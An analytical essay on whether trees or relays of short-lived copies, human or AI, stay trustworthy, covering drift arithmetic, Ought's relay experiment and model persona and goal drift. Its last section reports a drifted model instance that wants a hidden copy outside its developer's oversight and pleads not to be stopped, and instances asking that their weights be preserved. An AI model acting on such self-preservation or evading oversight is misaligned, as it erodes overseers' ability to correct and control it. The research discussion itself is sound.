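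| Rare breakdowns | Makes slow ones very unlikely | A billion copies have a billion chances to panic |
| Correlated failure | Leaves it untouched | Copies share a saved state and may read the same messages |

The two-hour limit works best against the most dramatic failures. Nobody becomes bored with existence in two hours, and hardly anyone develops psychosis. Most of the remaining failures, such as reduced effort or slight overconfidence, still produce answers that look sensible.

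Still, a reliable starting point helps. If the designers save a person's state when that person is rested, calm and healthy, every copy starts that way, whereas someone in the 300th year of a long run begins each day in whatever condition the previous day left them.

Designers can also test a short run far more thoroughly than a long one. If they run *n* copies on sample questions and none fails, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate for questions of that kind is below about

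3 / n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1.1 million failures in the ten-level tree. Three million clean runs would lower that upper bound to one in a million. They would take six million hours, less than 0.3 percent of the thinking in the tree. By contrast, directly testing how someone behaves after 500 years would require running them for that long.

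These tests also support an argument that the whole tree will stay trustworthy:

1. The person is trustworthy in the saved state.
2. Almost nothing that a copy could read in two hours would corrupt it.
3. So nearly all the copies on the bottom level give honest answers.
4. The copies above them therefore read mostly honest answers and stay trustworthy too, and the same reasoning applies at every level up to the top.

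The second step is plausible for ordinary text, since people often read for two hours without changing their values. It is less plausible for a message that some copy wrote to be as persuasive as possible, or for the most persuasive of a billion messages. The designers can test only the messages they think of. Even without such messages, an honest answer can still be wrong.

### Nothing learned, or nothing forgotten

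Suppose the designers allow as little carry-over as they can. Each copy sees its question and the answers to its subquestions, and the tree keeps nothing else. If one copy takes 90 minutes to discover that a popular argument is invalid, the next copy that encounters the argument has to discover this again or be taken in by it. Even a very large tree will keep making beginners' mistakes.

Ought describes several ways to keep more of the work done in earlier sessions. Workers could take turns on one question, each reading the last partial answer and leaving notes for the next. The system could save every reply and reuse it whenever someone asked the same question. It could also let workers revise old replies, and mark any work that relied on them as out of date.

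All of these methods preserve mistakes as well as discoveries. If the system saves a wrong reply, everyone who asks that question gets it. Revision helps only if somebody notices the error, and a copy of the person who made it may miss it too.

Opinions can also change a little each time one copy hands its notes to the next. Say the notes give a conclusion a 60 percent chance of being right, which is odds of 1.5 to one. Each copy rereads the same arguments and, without noticing, raises the odds by 1 percent. After *n* handovers the odds are

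1.5 × 1.01ⁿ.

After 100 handovers, the latest copy writes in the notes that the conclusion is 80 percent likely to be right. After 500, the figure is 99.5 percent, although nobody has found new evidence. At two hours per copy, 500 handovers take six weeks. Copies would tend to lean the same way, so their errors would build up instead of partly cancelling out, as the errors of different people might.

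How fast this happens depends on how the designers arrange the copies. In a ten-level tree, an answer passes through only nine handovers from bottom to top, so the same 1 percent error would raise 60 percent to just 62 percent. A chain of copies working in turn for 1,000 years would have about 4.4 million handovers.

Even a tree with few levels can mislead the copy at the top, because each copy selects which answers to pass on. An alarming claim deserves attention, so a copy that receives ten answers might reasonably pass on the most alarming one. If every copy did this, the message that reached the top would be the most alarming of a billion. The top copy would not know how many calmer messages had been left out, and might conclude that there was an emergency.

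Ought knew that failures could go unnoticed when every worker acts sensibly but nobody sees the whole. It suggested, among other things, a command that turns the entire tree into data, which a copy could then ask others to examine. But it recognized that examining something that large is itself a hard problem that copies would have to solve in small pieces, so the tree might already need the ability that the command was meant to help it develop.

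Ought also proposed pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of text. A copy can pass a pointer on without opening it, and several copies can each examine a small part of the text. This might protect them from a message that would harm anyone who read all of it. Pointers would be less useful against a mistaken moral theory, because someone has to understand the whole theory to judge it.

The designers might allow notes about facts and methods but forbid notes about values. That would work for a tree used to design bridges, but not for idealized deliberation, where the designers mainly want conclusions about values. Whatever notes they allow, they would have to check them for drift as carefully as they would check one person over many years.

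### Inventing what nobody has time to learn

Even good notes may not be enough if a subject takes longer to understand than a copy has. Yudkowsky challenged Christiano with the example of copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic. Each copy runs for one day in total and can just about understand algebra by the end of it. Yudkowsky asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization.

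This is a method for training neural networks, and Yudkowsky chose it because it has no simple everyday comparison. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the network's error changes as its settings change. A network with a million settings has a table with a trillion entries, too many to calculate. The method avoids the table by working out only its effect in one direction, *v*, for example with

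Hv ≈ [∇f(θ + εv) − ∇f(θ)] / ε

where f is the error, θ is the current settings, ∇f is the slope of the error and ε is a very small step. Someone who learned algebra this afternoon could follow instructions for calculating this, but would have no idea why anyone would want to.

Yudkowsky thought the copies could carry out a procedure, but worried that they would understand it no better than "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine" (a simple model of a computer), and so couldn't guide it with their good intentions. He was less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he believed "could do nice things".

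Christiano agreed that dividing up the work can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. But he thought that even people with only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He called the dispute a "disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

He didn't plan to test Yudkowsky's own example, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, though it no longer is. Willison (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But this doesn't answer the challenge, because a model that has already learned a great deal of mathematics is very different from a person who starts each day with arithmetic.

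Christiano made the most specific optimistic claim, guessing that a ten-level tree with a day per copy might start without calculus and reach general relativity. The tree would contain about three million years of thinking. He assumed that the copies could use pointers, and added that it was hard to know and that most people weren't so optimistic. The commenter cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what a typical copy would do with its day at each level of the tree. Christiano didn't answer in that thread.

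A physicist who uses calculus recognises familiar kinds of problems rather than looking up each rule as needed, and learning to do this takes months of practice. A copy could ask another copy to differentiate a function, but it would first have to realise that differentiating would help.

### Can two three-month lives replace a six-month one?

A similar argument took place in February 2025, in the comments under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. The post's author suggested building a faithful simulation of a top researcher working for three months. The simulated researcher would then help build a simulation of the same researcher working for six months. Repeated doubling would extend this to one year, two years and eventually decades. Twelve doublings from three months would reach about 1,000 years.

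The author proposed getting from three months to six by running many three-month copies that would together produce what one six-month copy might. They would also check whether the new six-month researcher was as competent as it should be. Small errors could add up over the doublings, but the author expected faithful copies to watch for such errors.

A commenter thought this was "very blatantly not viable-in-general", for two reasons. Some work has to be done in order because each step needs the result of the one before, so adding people doesn't speed it up. And if the copies work one after another, each can pass only a little of what it knows to the next.

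A standard formula shows how much the first objection matters. If a share *s* of a project must happen in order and *N* people divide the rest equally, a project that would take one person time *T* takes at least

T × [s + (1 − s) / N].

If 60 percent of a six-month project must be done in order, the project takes at least 3.6 months even with a billion copies, so no copy limited to three months could work on it from start to finish.

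HCH partly escapes this objection because time stops for a copy while it waits. If every copy in the ten-level tree asks its ten questions at once, the longest chain of thinking is ten copies long, or 20 hours. But if each copy asks one question at a time and reads the answer before choosing the next, the thinking can run in sequence for the full 2.2 billion hours, which is plenty of time for work that must happen in order.

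Narrow communication is therefore the more serious objection. A page of notes is a poor way to pass on a skill or a feeling that something is wrong with a proof. The quantity of information may be less of a problem. Landauer estimated that people retain a billion bits in a lifetime, which comes to only about 3,300 bits every two hours, or roughly 400 typed characters. A copy could easily write more than that.

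The commenter also ruled out dividing the work into very small pieces. If each copy did something as trivial as a single logical step, the copies together could carry out any computation, but their individual good sense would no longer make the result safe.

The post's author largely conceded the objection about efficiency, calling the proposal "very suboptimal" and saying it was only meant to illustrate how safety could survive several handovers. The objections don't refute the weaker claim that a series of short-lived copies might stay trustworthy while getting much less done than one long-lived person.

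### A relay of programmers

The commenter also said that Ought had tried roughly this experiment years earlier and that "it did not work at all". *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the best-documented human test, a relay that ran from September to November 2018 with Ought's help. Its results were poor.

The volunteers were 103 programmers who worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who hadn't seen the problem.

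The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The average is misleading because 15 of the problems had chains of five players or fewer, so nobody spent long on them.

Some chains succeeded, including one that solved a problem called Prize Strings in three short turns. Others came close. After 13 attempts at another problem, the players' answer was off by only about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players and made substantial progress, but they never fixed a mistake in one line of code because the code was too long to find it in ten minutes.

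One player later wrote that it felt like "collaborating with myself across time". This player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and a few times needed all ten minutes to read it. The best turns came when someone had already separated a small task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that the player could do without understanding the rest.

Players gradually learned to cross out dead ends, label their notes so others could tell what to skip, and spend whole turns tidying up. Goldhaber expected experience to matter, and thought the results didn't settle much about the larger idea, since the choice of problems, the mix of players, or the software could each have caused the failures. There was also no proper comparison with people working alone.

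I expect copies of one person would find handovers easier than strangers did, because they would share abbreviations and habits of thought. But they might be worse at finding one another's mistakes. If 41 strangers missed a bad line of code, 41 copies of the programmer who wrote it could easily miss it too.

More detailed notes don't always help, either. Discussing the relay, Goldhaber describes another experiment in which people took turns improving how they used a tool and could pass only limited information to the next person. People who received a theory of why something worked could do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. A copy that inherits a persuasive explanation may likewise stop looking for a better one.

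In 2019 Ought ran further experiments with software called Mosaic, which divided a task into a tree of subtasks and showed each person only their own part. This setup was closer to HCH than the relay was. Goldhaber and Evans acknowledged that if trees turned out to be important, the relay would be less relevant.

### The price of reading in

Every copy has to understand its task before it can add anything. Under a two-hour limit, a copy that needs 30 minutes for this has 90 minutes left to work, while one that needs 90 minutes has only 30. In the second case, the designers would need three times as many copies to get the same amount of work done, and no copy could do anything that took longer than half an hour.

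| Time limit | Left for work after 30 minutes of reading | Left for work after 90 minutes of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | None |
| 2 hours | 75% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 94% | 81% |
| 3 days of 8 hours | 98% | 94% |

In the ten-level tree, 90 minutes of reading per copy would take up about 1.7 billion of the 2.2 billion hours. The remaining 30 minutes would also come last, when a tired copy is most likely to settle for whatever is already in the notes.

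Reading time also tends to grow as a project succeeds, because there is more to know. Eventually some copies have to do nothing but shorten the notes, as some of the relay players did. A reader of the relay report suggested assigning one player in every few to do only this, chosen in advance and preferably good at writing. This would save time, but whoever shortens the notes also decides which doubts to leave out, and later copies won't know that anything is missing.

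A two-hour limit works well for questions that take little explanation, such as whether one step of a proof is valid, but poorly for moral philosophy, where someone may need weeks to see the appeal of a view they dislike.

### Alternatives to a short limit

Giving each copy several days, with sleep and company, would reduce fatigue and the share of time spent reading, and would let a distressed copy recover before it replies. Three days is still far too short for values to change much or for isolation to do lasting harm. The known breakdowns on meditation retreats sometimes began by the third day, but the people affected were often short of sleep and had nobody to talk to. However, a copy with three days has longer to dwell on its own ending, and its companions would need a future after it ends. Longer examples would also make training by imitation much more expensive, although Christiano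 said needing a million people "wouldn't be a dealbreaker".

Each node could be a small team instead of one person. Three people with different backgrounds could catch mistakes that copies of one person would share, and challenge opinions that had become too firm. One might notice that another had started to panic or stopped trying. The designers would have to choose people who could disagree without quarrelling. A team also has its own ways of failing, such as deferring to its most confident member, and every copy of the team would defer to the same person.

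In one long run, the designers could check the results against a fresh copy by starting one from the saved state every month and showing it the latest conclusions. The 2025 proposal suggests something similar, a varied group of copies that "are likely to break in slightly different ways" and so can notice and repair each other's faults. Such a comparison is meant to detect slow value change and opinions that harden without new evidence.

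If the older person needed three months to understand the arguments, the fresh copy will too, and by then the same arguments may have persuaded it for the same bad reasons. The designers could ask it to judge the conclusion before and after reading the arguments. If its judgment changed a lot, they would know which arguments to examine.

Choosing the person more carefully is the easiest alternative, and it helps with almost every failure that depends on temperament, including boredom, panic and distress about being a copy. The designers could test candidates on the actual work, for example by having them spend months passing notes to themselves and solving problems they had forgotten. Despite his objections, Yudkowsky said he would be more or less content to see Christiano given "the keys to the universe", expecting him to hand them back later. But no choice of person removes shared blind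 spots, and the more the designers rely on one exceptional candidate, the more the outcome depends on that person's undiscovered faults.

The time limit could vary by level. HCH as Harth described it gives every copy the same amount of time, but the copies near the top have the most to understand and the fewest others to correct them. The top three levels of the ten-level tree contain only 111 copies. If each had a month, including time for sleep, they would run for about 80,000 hours in total, less than 0.004 percent of the tree's total running time. The billion copies at the bottom could still have two hours each for small, well-defined questions.

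A month is short compared with the expeditions and simulated missions that most crews got through without serious illness, and 111 copies are few enough to watch individually. The top copies could read slowly, sleep on a conclusion and go back to an answer that had bothered them. They would still all be copies of one person and would still depend on notes from copies that no longer existed.

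## Whether models that stand in for the human drift as well

Nobody can run a billion copies of a person, so any real version of these schemes uses a trained model in the person's place. A model doesn't need sleep, and its developers can reset it to its exact starting state. But early models often lost track of their goals or slipped out of character in long runs. Models from 2026 still do this, but less often. A model that reads notes from an earlier run can also pick up that run's drift.

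### Borrowed weaknesses and new ones

Some weaknesses could come from the training data. In iterated amplification, the model learns to imitate a person at work, with no indication of which answers the person would take back after a night's sleep. Suppose one example in ten comes from the end of a long shift, when the person had begun to accept the first plausible answer. A model that copied this mixture would give about 111 million such answers in the ten-level tree, even if no node had run for long. A reset wouldn't help, because the habit would be part of the starting state. Developers could leave out examples from late in a session if they recorded when each one was produced.

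Models also learn from enormous amounts of other text before developers train them to act as an assistant. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) describe an argument that the assistant is like a barely sketched fictional character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. If so, a long and unusual conversation might bring out a character the developers never intended, perhaps a despairing or paranoid one.

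Long conversations also cause problems for models that people don't have. A model's instructions usually come at the beginning and make up less of the text as the conversation grows. If a model gave every word equal weight, 500 words of instructions would have 25 percent of the influence in a 2,000-word conversation and 0.5 percent in a 100,000-word one. Real models weight words unequally, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this dilution as a suspected cause of drift. It cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. A conversation may also grow longer than anything the model was trained on.

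*Prompting Against Persona Drift* also cites an argument that current models can't focus harder on a task as distractions increase. The telephone call in the clock test suggests that people can, at least for a while.

### Two copies with nothing to do

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a report, called a system card, on its pre-release tests of the model Claude Opus 4. In one experiment, researchers connected two instances of the model, told them they were free to do as they liked, and let them talk for 30 turns. In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most were discussing cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation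 contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic hadn't trained the model to do this, and called the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It was less common when Claude had a specific task or role, but about 13 percent of conversations in automated safety tests of this kind still reached it within 50 turns. One of these conversations began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended in Buddhist phrases.

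Ko and Geiping mention the possible explanation that each instance returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. If every reply were 10 percent more effusive than the last, the effusiveness would double after about seven replies and grow about 17-fold after 30. When Anthropic's researchers let the instances end the conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns, before the spiritual themes appeared. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because an instance that can leave may also talk differently from the start. The result also slightly supports keeping runs short.

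By April 2026 the spiritual state had gone, but the newer models got stuck in other ways. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models:

| Model | How many of its conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual affirmations and symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
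| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

Some instances invented a small shared task but dropped it within a few turns. These conversations are a poor model of deliberation because nobody had given the instances a question. The instances were more like the students whom Wilson left alone in a bare room.

Ko and Geiping had pairs of model instances debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They turned each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar messages had similar numbers, and adjusted for the topic. When a model debated itself, its conversations started out much like other models' and then moved towards an end state particular to that model.

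Their measure of how separate these end states were is weaker than it looks. For each model A and its nearest neighbour B, they calculated

S = d² / W_A

where d² is the average squared distance between A's final messages and B's, and W_A is the spread of A's own final messages. Every model scored above 1, which they took as evidence of separation. But d² equals W_A + W_B + D², where D is the distance between the centres of the two groups, so S can never be below 1. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Better evidence comes from repeated runs, which returned to similar end states, and from conversations without assigned sides, which separated in the same way.

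When different models debated each other, some had much more influence than others. Claude Haiku's partners tended to pick up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano easily picked up theirs. Designers who mix models to avoid shared mistakes could therefore lose some of the variety as soon as the models begin to talk, so they could first ask each model for its answer separately.

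### A simulated year in business

A person in one long run has to pursue the same aim for years. The nearest test for models is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which models ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was simple, but a run took more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Performance varied widely. The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager* reports that models sometimes did better than humans and sometimes spiralled into conspiracy theories.

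This apparent psychological breakdown may come from the model continuing a story. Once the record of a run reads like the story of a failing business, the model may write what a desperate owner would write because that is a plausible continuation.

The second version of the test is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the business runs for a simulated year, and some suppliers try to exploit the agent. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a talk on the project, put the test's length at 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on the same slide. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* explains that the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, so an idle agent would run out of money after 250 days. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 finished the year with more than $7,000. The same summary gives a human baseline of $63,000 and attributes the models'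 shortfall to lapses in negotiating, checking suppliers and keeping to a strategy.

By early 2026 good models could keep a business going for a year without collapsing, but they didn't run it very well. The published scores are averages of only five runs, and a model that got through all five could still have a true collapse rate as high as 45 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Thinking harder at each step may not help much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Fable 5 did best on the test at "high" effort rather than at the maximum.

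Programmers report a clearer improvement. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview stayed on task in long coding sessions, and that early testers could for the first time leave a model to work alone for many hours. But its mistakes could be subtler and take longer to check, which would make the parent's job harder in a tree.

### Losing the goal, losing the character

*Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift, a model's departure from the goal it started with. The researchers put agents under pressure from competing goals, or had them first pursue a different goal as a means to the main one, in runs that sometimes exceeded 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift more when the pressure was strong and the task required them to adapt over a long time. The researchers also found evidence that agents became more likely to repeat patterns from their own history as it grew, so an agent that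 has spent 50 steps on a side goal may continue simply because it has been doing so.

A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents drifted much less. The agents ran a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, and they mostly kept to this goal even when the researchers pressed them to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not correct it.

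A model can also drift from its usual character while keeping its goal. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks patterns of activity inside three models to see how far they move from their usual assistant role. Another model played the user in 100 conversations on each subject, each of up to 15 turns. The models drifted only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, but a long way when the user was working through emotional problems or the conversation turned to philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness.

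This is a concern for idealized deliberation, which requires a lot of philosophy. However, the conversations were about the models themselves, and a long discussion of population ethics might have less effect. A model that leaves the assistant role may still reason well, but the developers' checks on the assistant may no longer apply to it.

Models can also drift during coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested models at 12 points along a real coding session of 9,643 steps and found drift across 23 models from ten organisations, mostly in how they described their identity and in their tone. Length explains only part of the difference from the 15-turn conversations, because some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Models that reason at length before answering were no more reliable than the rest.

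An anchoring technique at least partly reversed the drift, moving all 23 models back towards their normal assistant manner. This is encouraging for designers who can't start over, but it doesn't show that the models' judgment recovered too.

### Copies and endings

For a person, learning that they are a short-lived copy might be the worst part of HCH. Models usually respond calmly to questions about being short-lived copies, though the calm is hard to interpret.

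For the June 2026 system card, Anthropic interviewed four versions of Mythos 5 saved at different points in training. Each version received a document explaining the interview and answered 35 fixed questions, including some about its own retirement. The three later versions gave ten interviews each. All 30 instances chose to take part, and none asked for its own conversation to continue, but they consistently asked Anthropic to preserve the weights (the numbers that define a model) of retired versions.

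That resembles Hanson's prediction that spurs would care more about the survival of the person they share than about their own few hours of life. But all the instances also warned that training could have made them sound calm whatever their real state. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports the same doubt. That model rated its own situation as mildly positive, with high consistency across interviews, yet its most frequent concern was that it might answer positively only because of its training. Agreement between instances can't settle this, since they all had the same training.

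Measurements inside the model are slightly less reassuring. Anthropic used probes that respond to patterns associated with emotions. Most of the sentences that scored highest for sadness were about not retaining conversations, a topic 8.5 times as common among them as in the answers overall. The probes also react to the surface meaning of words, so they may detect only that a sentence is about loss.

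A model's calm can break down in a long conversation. Anthropic's researchers picked out three transcripts in which Mythos 5 had drifted during a simulated therapy session. In one it wanted to be thanked, in another it described a pull towards having a hidden copy outside Anthropic's oversight, and in the third it pleaded, "Don't stop running me". The researchers then asked these instances the usual interview questions, and the instances rated their situation more negatively than others had. These cases were selected, and the model's overall rate of such drift was low, but they suggest that a fresh instance's acceptance of its ending is weak evidence about an instance that has spent hours discussing it.

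Models may also frighten one another. Anthropic describes a Mythos Preview instance that was directing several others and told one that speed mattered because it might die. When asked about its messages, the instance agreed that the tone was off. None of these interviews measured whether a model does worse work after learning that it is one of a billion instances and will end when it answers, which is what HCH's designers most need to know.

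### What a reset clears and what comes back

A model doesn't get hungry or sleepy, and its weights normally stay fixed while it works, so any drift during a run depends on the text in its context. A tired person recovers overnight, but a model given the same long conversation the next day starts from the same place. Developers can remove the drift completely by clearing all of that text. Doing the same for a person would require brain emulation, which has not been invented.

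Resetting a model doesn't change its weights, so any flaws its copies share remain. A different model may still make many of the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model and a group of people. With a perfect method for choosing between answers, a model and people together would have been right about 78 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the two models. In practice, the methods the researchers tried for choosing between human and model answers did slightly worse on average than relying on whichever source was better. People could catch mistakes that a tree of models would miss, but designers would need to work out when to use people's answers.

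Long tasks also need some memory, which can bring back most of what a reset removes. When a session grows too long, developers often use compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary so the model can continue. *ContextEcho* found that this didn't reliably undo the drift. A summary may preserve the tone and assumptions of the model that wrote it, and the hedge fund experiment suggests that even a good model may accept them as normal.

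Notes can also fail in a more ordinary way, by leaving out context the reader needs. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes wrote tersely and left notes that referred to details the reader wouldn't have. Prompting could correct this, but without it, the next instance might guess at the missing details or repeat the work, much as the relay programmers did.

Designers could check how the notes affect a model's conclusions by running the same question with and without them. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it interviewed saved versions of Mythos 5, giving half of the instances a summary written by the previous version. Both halves made the same main request, that such consultations become permanent, so the summaries can't have been its only source. In a tree of models, a conclusion that appeared only among instances with notes would need further checking. It might rest on a discovery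 that a fresh instance had no time to repeat, or on a mistake that one instance made and the rest inherited.
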